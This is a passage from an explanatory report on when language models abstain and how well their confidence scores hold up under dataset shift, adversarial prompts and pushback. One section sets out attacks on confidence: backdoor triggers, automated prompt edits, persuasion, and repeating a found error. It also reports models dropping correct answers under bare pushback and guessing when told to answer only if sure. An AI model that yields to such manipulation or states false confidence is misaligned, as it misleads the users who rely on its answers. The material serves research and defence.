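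Changed answers do break the guarantee, because the protocol assumes a fixed target function. Suppose the learner has concluded that a is the instigator and b is the peacemaker, and then a reforms and c starts picking fights. The learner is now wrong about four of the sixteen groups, such as c alone. It doesn't abstain on them, so it never receives the labels that would correct it. Adding the date to every input would turn changed answers into new questions, but then the hypothesis class would have to contain functions that change over time. If the instigator could change on any day, no past label would rule out a change tomorrow, and the learner would have to abstain every evening when a change could affect the answer.

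### A threshold moved from TriviaQA to NQ-Open

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested confidence scores for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They fitted the scores on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, then used them without refitting on NQ-Open, which consists of questions people typed into a search engine. Both sets call for short factual answers, and the model had no documents to consult.

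They compared two ways of deciding whether to release an answer. The calibrated filter uses the P(True) score from the second section. If z is the model's raw score for the token "True" minus its raw score for "False", the confidence is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β)),

with α and β fitted on 500 graded TriviaQA answers. The learned selector is a fine-tuned copy of the model. Terven and colleagues trained it on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 other TriviaQA questions to predict whether an answer is correct, then calibrated it on the same 500 answers as the filter. Both methods judged identical answers and released those with p above τ. The tests used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, and the selector's results average three training runs.

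| Threshold | Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk | NQ-Open points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Calibrated filter | 40% | 23% | 21% | 63% | −6.0 |
| 0.65 | Learned selector | 41% | 16% | 15% | 46% | −1.6 |
| 0.85 | Calibrated filter | 0.1% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% | −0.2 |
| 0.85 | Learned selector | 21% | 11% | 4% | 34% | −0.8 |

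With both thresholds pooled, the filter's selective risk rose from 23.0% on TriviaQA to 63.6% on NQ-Open, and the selector's rose from 14.5% to 43.0%. Calibrated scores would have kept it below 35% at the lower threshold and below 15% at the higher one. A system that always abstains scores zero, so on NQ-Open both methods did worse than answering nothing. (The filter's figures at 0.85 mean little, because it released only two TriviaQA answers, both right, and one NQ-Open answer, which was wrong.)

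The selector's scores changed on the new questions, so it withheld far more answers, though still too few. Its average coverage fell from 30.9% to 9.5%. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.852 on TriviaQA and 0.787 on NQ-Open, while the filter's AUROC dropped from 0.779 to 0.648.

Raising the selector's threshold τ from 0.60 to 0.90 cut its selective risk from 16.1% to 1.6% on a fixed panel of 200 TriviaQA questions, but only from 39.2% to 38.5% on 200 NQ-Open questions. Coverage on NQ-Open fell from 17.0% to 2.2%, so the selective risk at the higher threshold is based on only four or five answers per training run.

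Terven and colleagues also trained the model itself to abstain, using four variants of reinforcement learning. The best variant had a selective risk of 22.1% on TriviaQA and 48.5% on NQ-Open, and all four scored below zero on NQ-Open.

Some of the apparent errors are probably correct answers. The automatic grader accepted an answer only if it matched a listed reference answer after minor normalisation. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses, 75 from each dataset, and found 40 correct answers that the grader had marked wrong, 21 in TriviaQA and 19 in NQ-Open. They deliberately sampled different types of response, so these counts don't give an overall rate of grading errors. Also, only one person checked the labels, which ChatGPT had proposed. If the selector assigns high confidence to a correct answer that the grader rejects for its wording, a stricter threshold won't remove that "error".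 This may partly explain why stricter thresholds helped so little on NQ-Open.

With the reviewed labels, the selector's result on NQ-Open improved to −0.4 points per hundred questions (95% interval −1.5 to +0.6), so it may be no worse than always abstaining. The review covered only a small part of the responses, and the study covers one model, short English questions and a single change of dataset.

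### What carries over to new questions

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets to predict whether an answer is correct. Training on a thousand graded answers worked almost as well.

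They tested the resulting scores on three kinds of shift. The first was subject matter. The training data contained almost no social science, but the scores were about as good there as in other subjects. The second was format. They trained on multiple-choice questions and tested on open-ended ones, and the reverse. The scores carried over in both directions, though less easily from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The third was to questions with no known answer, on which the fine-tuned models gave lower confidence than methods without such training.

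Calibration carried over well from multiple-choice to open-ended questions only when fine-tuning changed the model's internal features. A probe, which leaves the model unchanged, did not carry over well.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked whether the scores merely reflect which questions are hard. They replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so that only the question could help predict the grade. The resulting scores were about as good as those from an ordinary probe, though clearly worse than those from the full method. Such scores therefore partly reflect which topics the model tends to get wrong, and that part may be of little use on a topic the training data didn't cover.

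These results are compatible with those of Terven and colleagues, whose training data came from one dataset instead of 16. Kapoor and colleagues mainly measured AUROC and average calibration error, rather than the payoff at a threshold fixed in advance. The selector of Terven and colleagues also carried over reasonably well by AUROC. A score can keep most of its ability to rank answers on new questions even if the share of correct answers at a confidence of 0.85 changes considerably.

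Later work on probes finds that transfer depends on how similar the tasks are. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer correctly. They averaged the model's activations separately for questions it got right and questions it got wrong, then scored each new question by its position along the line between the two averages. Trained on TriviaQA, the probe worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, and even on simple sums. On birth years, its AUROC was 10 to 22 points higher than that of the best alternative they tried. But on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, it stayed near chance however many TriviaQA questions they used. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the signal was strongest in the largest.

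Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of internal signal on seven datasets. Probes lost accuracy when they moved to another dataset of the same type, such as from one set of trivia questions to another. They lost more when the type of task changed, such as from open questions to multiple choice. Raw activations did best on familiar data but lost much of their advantage on new data. Accuracy fell less with simpler summaries, such as the probabilities of the most likely tokens. More complex probes generally transferred worse, probably because they had learned patterns specific to one dataset.

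This makes it risky to choose a confidence score by its results on a familiar benchmark. Still, a score can remain partly informative even after a large shift. Srey and colleagues applied probes trained on short benchmark questions to individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. Results varied, but some probes were competitive with ones trained on a limited number of labels from the new setting.

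*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes did not transfer reliably between more distant tasks. The probes were trained in one of three areas (factual recall, logical reasoning or mathematics) and tested in another. Whether calibration improved varied with the model and the amount of training data, with no stable pattern. Transfer was more reliable between datasets that require similar reasoning.

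*Shared Doubt* (2026) reports that confidence probes can work in a language they weren't trained on. They transfer best between closely related languages with the same script, and worst to the most distant language tested.

### Answers that have changed since training

While all of these tests change the questions, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, studied questions whose answers had changed. They collected 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. They tested six models on these, with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training data that ended between September 2022 and June 2024. For instance, when asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique.

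Ordinary confidence scores were almost useless for identifying which facts had changed. Token entropy, semantic entropy and several classifiers trained on activations had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that no method based on uncertainty or correctness can detect such changes.

Their own entropy figures suggest a slightly weaker conclusion. Entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers to unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated answers, and 2.93 for names that had never held the position, so the model does seem somewhat less certain of outdated answers than of correct ones. But with a cut-off at the 80th percentile of entropy, 55% of outdated answers passed, and the model was more confident in 31% of them than in the median correct answer. A system that searches the web only when the model is uncertain would fail to check many outdated answers.

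Elbadry and colleagues did much better with a probe trained directly on whether a fact had changed. It reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95 on facts absent from its training data. The activations cannot contain news from after the model's training, so the probe presumably relies on signs that a fact is liable to change. Their experiments suggest that it responds to competition between possible holders of a position. To train such a probe, developers also need a list of changed facts, which they can compile only after the changes happen.

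Questions about new events are easier for some models to recognise. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about events in date order to find where their knowledge ends. Beyond that point, Gemma 3 4B declined to answer 13% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%, which suggests that training strongly affects this behaviour. When models do answer, their answers can be reasonable but false. For example, George Foreman died in March 2025, but a model with older training data may say he is still alive when asked when he died.

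### Grading answers from the new source

The obvious remedy is to grade some answers to the new questions and refit the score or threshold. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tried a version of this on BERT, which finds answers in a passage of text and is much smaller and older than current language models. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. Answers to which BERT assigned a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on the other datasets, so no single threshold suited both.

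Kamath and colleagues assumed that developers can't foresee the exact questions users will ask, but can collect other questions unfamiliar to the model. They trained a small classifier to predict the model's errors from its top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They used 1,600 SQuAD examples and 1,600 from a second dataset for training, and 400 more from each to tune the classifier's settings. They then tested it on a mix of SQuAD and a third dataset.

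The system could answer 56.1% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48.2% when it used BERT's own probability. When the classifier had graded examples from SQuAD alone, the share answered was 53.7%, so the unfamiliar examples accounted for only part of the gain. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 74.9%. The gains were larger when the second and third datasets resembled each other, such as when both used snippets from web pages. None of the other datasets helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

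If developers can name the kinds of question in advance, they can set a separate threshold for each. Selective risk is a weighted average of the risks within each kind, so if each is below 10%, the total is below 10% for any mixture of those kinds. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this idea on multiple-choice questions. With one threshold for all questions, selective risk exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials when the mixture of kinds changed.

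Setting separate thresholds for groups and subgroups eliminated the violations for two of three models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, but the share of questions the systems answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of those two models answered no questions, and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group. Separate thresholds also give no protection if the questions within a group become harder.

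Setting a threshold for a new group takes relatively few labels. Salem and colleagues require a statistical upper limit on the error rate to fall below the target. If n released answers contain no errors, the upper limit at 95% confidence is below 10% once 0.9ⁿ is less than 0.05, which takes 29 answers. More answers are needed if some are wrong, and 5 errors in 100 answers are slightly too many to establish a rate below 10%. If the system answers a fifth of the questions, getting 100 released answers takes about 500 questions.

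Empirical studies report similar numbers. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) set thresholds for classifying texts in low-resource languages, aiming for the output to include the correct label 90% of the time. Even 20 labeled texts per language were enough to achieve this on average, but the rate varied across deployments with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. This fell to about 3 points with 100 labeled texts and 2 points with 200.

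Training a new confidence score is a different task, but it also takes a moderate number of graded answers. Srey and colleagues trained useful probes on 128 to 256, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues on about 160. However, a system that serves many subjects and languages needs a separate set of this size for each one where the old scores fail.

Old labels and new, ungraded questions can't generally replace labels for the new questions. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves this for procedures that output sets of possible labels. Even unlimited new questions show only what people now ask, so two situations with the same questions but different correct answers look identical. If the mix of questions has changed but the correct answers have not, conformal methods can sometimes correct for the change by reweighting old labels,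 under conditions that a later section describes. But the new questions can't confirm that the answers are unchanged.

### Shifts that go unnoticed

Developers have no reason to collect new labels if they don't know that anything has changed. Some shifts leave signs that are visible without grading answers. In the test by Terven and colleagues, the selector's coverage fell by about two thirds on NQ-Open, and a developer who monitored how often the system abstained would have noticed. Such a drop indicates that the questions are different, but not what the new error rate is. An outdated answer leaves no such sign when the question, the response and the score are all the same as last year.

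Routine grading of random answers can miss a shift that affects few users. Suppose 1% of answers now concern a new subject on which 60% are wrong, while the other 99% still have a selective risk of 10%. The overall selective risk rises only from 10% to 10.5%. Developers would have to grade more than 14,000 answers for that rise to exceed two standard errors, even if they knew the old rate exactly.

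Even a benchmark's official calibration data can come from a different distribution than its test data. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* also fitted thresholds on the official development part of AfriSenti, a collection of texts in African languages, and tested them on its official test part. The output included the correct label only 79.8% of the time for Moroccan Arabic and 84.8% for both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin, below the intended 90%. When the same texts were shuffled and split at random, all three reached 90%. Developers need to calibrate with labeled questions from their users, and to keep collecting labels as those questions change.

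## What happens when inputs are chosen to produce errors?

The users in the previous section asked questions that differed from the ones developers had graded, but they weren't trying to make the system fail. Someone who wants errors can search for questions that the system answers wrongly with high confidence, and needs to find only one.

### Repeating a single error

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that an adversary who finds one error in a fixed system can simply submit the same input again and again. If these repeats make up a share m of all questions, and the system answers a share e of the other questions wrongly, the joint error rate is

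(1 − m)e + m.

With e = 0.1%, the joint error rate is about 50% when half the questions are repeats and 99% when 99% of them are. The error rate in testing mainly affects how long it takes to find an error to repeat, and has almost no effect on the joint error rate. An adversary who tries ordinary questions at random needs an average of 1,000 questions to find an error at e = 0.1%, and 10,000 at e = 0.01%.

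The argument assumes that the system gives the same answer every time. If it samples its answers and gets the question wrong 60% of the time, the error rate approaches 60% instead. The argument applies even to simple subjects, including those where the target function belongs to a known class with a small VC dimension. It also applies without an adversary, since thousands of students may ask a chatbot about the same homework problem in the same week.

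A learner that sees the right answer after each error can memorise it, so the same input causes only one error. A KWIK learner answers no input wrongly unless its run has failed. In a failed run, repeating an input can cause repeated errors, as it can with a language model, because the learner never receives a label for an input that it answers. Developers can correct a language model once they learn of an error, but until then every repeat of the question produces another wrong answer, and the correction also has to work for other wordings.

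### An experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the argument on images of eight handwritten lowercase letters, with 56,000 images for training. For each letter, they took one image that a trained classifier had misclassified and made 3,000 copies, each with the brightness of one pixel changed very slightly. They mixed these 24,000 near-copies with 24,000 ordinary letters.

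SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns to classify and to abstain at the same time, abstained on 21% of ordinary letters and made errors on only 0.02% of the rest. On the mixture, it made many more errors but abstained only slightly more often, on 24%. Goldwasser and colleagues report an error rate of 76.78%, but this can't be the selective risk on the whole mixture. If SelectiveNet abstained on the ordinary letters as often as before, they made up over half of its answers, so at most 48% of the answers could be wrong. The figure may describe the near-copies alone.

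The same network handled a natural shift well. When half the test images were capital letters, which were absent from its training data, it abstained on 46% of all images, mostly the capitals, and its error rate was 0.81%. Unlike the near-copies, which look like ordinary letters, capitals look unfamiliar.

The near-copies stand out only as a group, because ordinary handwriting doesn't produce 3,000 almost identical letters. To exploit this, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell the unlabelled test images from the training images, and abstained on those it confidently identified as test images. With a suitable cut-off, this led to few errors on the mixture and few abstentions on ordinary letters. SelectiveNet and a language model with a fixed answering threshold both have their abstention rules set before the test inputs arrive, so neither can use such a pattern. A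 later section describes the full algorithm and its guarantees.

### Prompts that move the confidence score

An adversary can also try to change the confidence score. Raising a wrong answer's score above the threshold makes the system release it, which violates the KWIK requirement that every answer be accurate. Lowering a right answer's score below the threshold makes the system abstain, and enough of these abstentions would exceed the KWIK limit on how often a learner can say "I don't know."

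Early attacks required access to the model's training. In *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), the attackers tampered with a model so that a trigger in the prompt greatly increased its uncertainty on multiple-choice questions but left its preferred answer unchanged.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, used automated searches for small changes to a question that would lower the confidence a model states in words. The searches needed access only to the prompt. The main tests covered Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, three sets of questions, and four ways of asking for the answer and the confidence. On average across these tests, one search method lowered the stated confidence on 29.3% of questions and another on 42.5%, both by about 18 points. A drop of that size would lower a stated confidence of 95% to 77%, so a system with a threshold of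 85% would abstain, and nothing limits how often an adversary can force this.

The searches targeted only confidence, but they also changed 22% and 42% of the originally correct answers. Some of the edits may have altered the meaning of the question, so a different answer isn't necessarily an error. The effect on confidence also depended heavily on how the model stated it. When GPT-3.5 immediately gave an answer letter and a confidence number, its average confidence on medical questions fell only from 94.0% to 93.7% under one attack. When Llama rated each step of its reasoning, its average confidence on another question set fell from 83.6% to 61.4%.

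Wording that isn't meant to cause errors can have a similar effect. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that an extra answer option can make models abstain on questions they can answer, even though their middle layers still represent the correct answer. Larger models can be less prone to this. This complicates the Second Guess method from an earlier section, because some of the changed choices it treats as doubt may be reactions to the added "I don't know" option.

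Persuasion can make a model's confidence score too high. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters factual questions, then replied to each answer with a message meant to persuade the model to change it. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy before and after the message. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the gap grew from 6 to 26 points when the score was the probability of the answer's tokens, and from 22 to 42 points when it was the model's stated confidence. For Gemma 2 9B, the gap grew by about 5 points on both scores. In conversations where confidence rose, 23.7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong.

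Confidence scores can react differently to the same message. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared four of them on Qwen2.5-7B. Stated confidence fell as the conversation continued, even when accuracy was flat or rising, while the probability of the answer's tokens often rose. P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true, hardly changed after most replies. But when a user argued for a particular wrong answer and the model switched to it from a correct one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. A threshold on P(True) would therefore catch many of these errors. This may not hold for other models, since Zhang and colleagues found that persuasion also widened P(True)'s calibration gap for Llama, from 23 to 32 points.

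### "Are you sure?"

Users often question an answer without meaning to mislead the model, and their doubts may be justified. Pushback helps if it corrects more answers than it spoils, but in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), asking models to think again changed so many correct answers that accuracy fell.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the outcome depends on how much the model may write before it answers again. He gave four open models with up to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, then told them: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, accuracy changes by

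(1 − a)c − ak.

Pushback therefore raises accuracy exactly when a is below c/(c + k). With replies of at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. Because about two thirds of its answers were initially right, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, within the margin of error. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

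High confidence gave only partial protection. Even with the longer replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. So a correct answer can pass a confidence threshold, and the model can still abandon it when the user pushes back without giving an argument.

Two other small models did much worse in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). After pushback, a Qwen model changed 42% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12.5% of its wrong answers. For a Llama model, the figures were 43% and 14%. By Lee's rule, such pushback would improve accuracy only if fewer than about a quarter of the first answers were right.

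Pushback of this kind contains no evidence about the correct answer. When a message does contain evidence, a model should adjust its confidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time prefers the other. The model's confidence should fall to

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared this ideal with the behaviour of Gemma 3 12B on questions about the latitudes of cities. They invented an adviser and told the model how accurate the adviser was. When the prompt didn't show the model its first answer, opposing advice shifted its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. In the example, a shift that large would lower confidence to 0.63. Supporting advice shifted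 the model's confidence by about the right amount.

When Gemma's initial confidence was 0.77, it changed its answer about half the time after opposing advice from an adviser who was right 50% of the time on two-option questions, which is no better than a coin flip. Showing the model its first answer lowered the average rate of switching after opposing advice from 85% to 39%. The model still reacted to the advice 2.0 times as strongly as the ideal, but seeing its own answer raised its confidence, which partly masked the overreaction.

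The fact that a model keeps an answer under pushback isn't evidence that the answer is right either. Tran collected 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B kept after being asked once to answer again. The model corrected two of them after further requests, none in a new conversation, and 75–95% when a user supplied the correct answer. When given the option to abstain, it did so on 94% of these errors, but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed correct.

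### Errors selected by a search

Searching for the highest score can produce errors the same way an adversary does. Many systems generate several candidate answers or plans and keep the one that scores best. If a few wrong candidates have very high scores, a longer search is more likely to find one of them.

Suppose that a system generates candidate solutions to a problem independently, and that on average, out of every 1,000:

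- 100 have a score of 0.9, and 90 of these are right.
- 899 have a score of 0, and all are wrong.
- 1 has a flaw that gives it a score of 0.99, and it is wrong.

The average gap between score and accuracy is only 0.1 percentage points, so the score would pass almost any calibration test. The system picks the highest-scoring candidate and releases it if its score exceeds 0.85.

| Candidates searched | Chance of finding a flawed one | Selective risk |
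|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 67% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As the search gets longer, the winning score rises from 0.9 to 0.99 while the answers get worse. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would make the problem worse, because the system would then release only flawed candidates. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate would be safe in this example if 99% of candidates scoring 0.99 were right. But the search depends on the accuracy of the highest scores, and developers have the fewest graded answers for those. Here, a sample of 1,000 candidates would contain one flawed candidate on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

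Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for high scores is also a search of this kind, but it changes the model's weights instead of choosing among finished answers. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including errors whose scores are too high.

A second score can help filter the highest-scoring answers only if it separates right from wrong among them. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested this on answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 from a Mistral and a Qwen model, using 500 errors and 500 correct answers from each. Agreement among repeated answers had an AUROC of about 0.51, close to chance. The best signal, entropy at the model's final layer, reached 0.69 to 0.73. Across all answers at that confidence level, withholding the most doubtful fifth raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 points. These answers did not come from a search for high scores, and such a search might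 leave errors that are even harder to detect.

### Do defences hold?

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to change its answer without a reason. When Lee gave Qwen3-4B this instruction, the share of right answers it abandoned after pushback went from 7.9% to 7.3%, which is no measurable effect. Adjusting the model's internal activations made it keep wrong answers as well as right ones. In a test where the model had to answer without reasoning, one adjustment stopped it from abandoning any right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee then applied the adjustment only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points for a version that used the answer key instead of the classifier.

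Obadinma and Zhu likewise conclude that common defences against attacks on stated confidence are largely ineffective or make things worse.

Confidence scores work better when they are trained on hostile conversations. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, MTCal, to predict from the model's hidden activations how likely an answer is to be correct at each stage of a conversation, including after persuasion. On TriviaQA, it reduced the gap between Llama's confidence and accuracy after the first persuasive message from 26 points to 2. An MTCal network trained on TriviaQA worked nearly as well on two other question sets.

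MTCal mostly corrects the average, though. Over whole conversations, the mean squared error of Llama's score on TriviaQA fell only from 0.222 to 0.200, so MTCal doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the token probabilities do. The tests also used persuasive messages from the same collection as the training. An adversary who knew about MTCal could look for messages that raise its score on wrong answers, but Zhang and colleagues report no test of this.

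Detectors for unusual inputs have done badly in such tests. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner found ways around all ten methods they examined for detecting adversarial inputs to image classifiers. A detector that blocks every known attack may still fail against one designed to evade it. Goldwasser and colleagues' own detector caught the near-copied letters, but the adversary in that experiment did not try to hide them from it.

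## Could a broadly useful model never be wrong?

A program that answers "I don't know" to every question withstands all the attacks in the previous section because it never gives a wrong answer, but it is useless. The important question is how much a system can answer without making any errors. Both gaps in the training data and results from the theory of computation limit this amount.

### Facts that appear only once

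Developers first train a language model to predict the text of a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model that predicts text well must state falsehoods, even if every document it learned from is true.

Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Knowing that one person had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday doesn't reveal what her neighbour had. Arithmetic is different, because a model can learn the rules of addition and apply them to new sums.

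The result also relies on a different kind of calibration from the one in the earlier sections, where a system was calibrated if its confidence matched its accuracy. Kalai and Vempala call a base model calibrated if the statements it produces with probability z have an average frequency of z in real text. Such a model imitates how often people write things, and people often write things that are not in the training data.

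The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next fact will be new at about the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. This works because, if one of n + 1 random examples is set aside, its fact is missing from the other n exactly when it appears once among all n + 1. Each example is equally likely to be the one set aside, so the chance that its fact is new is the expected share of examples whose fact appears once.

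Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of these are the only statement about that person. Then about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people missing from the data, and a calibrated model must make new statements about as often. It can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these new statements are false. Almost 20% of everything it says about birthdays is therefore wrong. (The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If Einstein's birthday appears a thousand times, it counts a thousand times in the total.)

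Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99% for any training method:

share of false statements ≥ s − miscalibration − 300·(facts/falsehoods) − 7/√n.

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, n is the number of training documents, and the fraction is the number of true statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. The bound assumes that, given the data, all unseen statements are equally likely. It works well for lunches, because there are far more false claims about who ate what and where than true ones. For birthdays the fraction is 1/364, so the third term is 82 percentage points and the bound is useless. A later theorem covers this case.

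The bound doesn't explain every kind of error. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent citations, because an article's title usually appears in many places and so few titles are missing from the training data. They see none for arithmetic errors either. These errors must have other causes, such as too little model capacity. Kalai and Vempala also warn that their result doesn't make false statements inevitable, since training after the first stage can reduce them while worsening calibration.

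Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent errors, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data. If true statements are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that produces any new statements will almost certainly produce some false ones. More training data doesn't change this. The model can avoid errors only by keeping to statements it was trained on.

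When facts are connected, a KWIK learner can answer about cases it has never seen, as it could for new groups in the bar from the first section. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays lack these connections. Every date remains possible for each new person, so a KWIK learner would have to abstain once per person and store each birthday in a table.

### Why only base models must err

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended this argument to models that may answer questions with "I don't know". They showed that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

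The version without questions is simpler. Suppose there are v true statements and m plausible false ones. Turn the base model into a classifier that accepts a statement as true if the model produces it with a probability above 1/m. Test this classifier on an equal mix of true statements, drawn as they occur in real text, and random false ones. Then

model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − v/m − δ,

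where δ is the difference between how often real text and the model's own output contain statements that the classifier accepts. The proof has three steps:

1. If the classifier accepts k of the false statements, the model produces each of them with a probability above 1/m. Together they make up more than k/m of its output.
2. If the classifier rejects true statements that make up a share r of real text, then rejected statements make up at least r − δ of the model's output. True statements account for at most v/m of this, because the model produces each rejected one with a probability of at most 1/m. The rest is false.
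3. The model's error rate is therefore at least k/m + r − δ − v/m. The classifier's error rate is (k/m + r)/2, which gives the bound.

No classifier can identify the correct birthday of someone who doesn't appear in the training data, so a model with a small δ must make errors about such people.

For arbitrary facts with questions, Kalai and colleagues bound the joint error rate, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. With N training examples, at least m wrong answers to each question, and a share s of examples that contain the only answer to their question, the joint error rate is at least

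s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. In the birthday example, s is 20%, m is 364 and N is 100 million. If δ is zero, the joint error rate is at least 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose joint error rate would be at most 20.1% here, so the lower bound is nearly as high as it could be.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ isn't zero, the model could predict text better by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted statements together, and training usually makes such simple improvements. Later training optimizes for other objectives and can increase δ.

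A model that abstains when it should has a large δ. Suppose real text always gives a date, but the model gives the right date for the 80% of people who appear in its training data and says "I don't know" about the rest. The classifier accepts all of the model's output but only 80% of real text, so δ is 20 percentage points. That is enough to cancel s, so the bound no longer requires any errors, though the model's coverage is limited to 80% of people. The model is also perfectly calibrated in the earlier sense, because it answers with full confidence and is always right.

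Kalai and colleagues hold that errors are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a system made of a calculator and a table of questions and answers. It answers questions such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, works out sums such as 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

The calculator lets this system answer infinitely many questions, but they are a small part of what people ask a chatbot. Its builders also must check every entry in the table and replace outdated ones. To recognise more wordings, they could add a language model that matches each question to an entry, but this model could confuse a question about ibuprofen and warfarin with one about ibuprofen and paracetamol. This system disproves the claim that every language system must err, but it doesn't show that a broadly useful one can avoid errors.

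### Why grading rewards guesses

Later training could teach models to abstain, but they often still guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most benchmarks use the ordinary exam grading from the second section, which gives a guess a higher expected score than abstention. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

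Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The careful model abstains on the other 40, while the guesser answers them all and gets 4 right. The guesser then has 64 correct answers and 36 errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold τ in each question's instructions and deducting τ/(1 − τ) points for an error:

| Stated threshold | Penalty per error | Careful model | Guesser |
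|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −260 |

If the instructions state the threshold, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, a model that abstains often will do best under some penalties, and one that rarely abstains will do best under others. Kalai and colleagues want to change the established benchmarks rather than add new tests for false statements, because developers compete on the established ones.

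This gives developers a reason to tolerate guessing, but it doesn't show how many errors the grading causes. Ravikumar's *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites indirect evidence from Yin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call tools they didn't have, although the training involved no tools. Ravikumar's explanation is that rewarding only correct final answers teaches a model to always produce something. The training may have had other effects too, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

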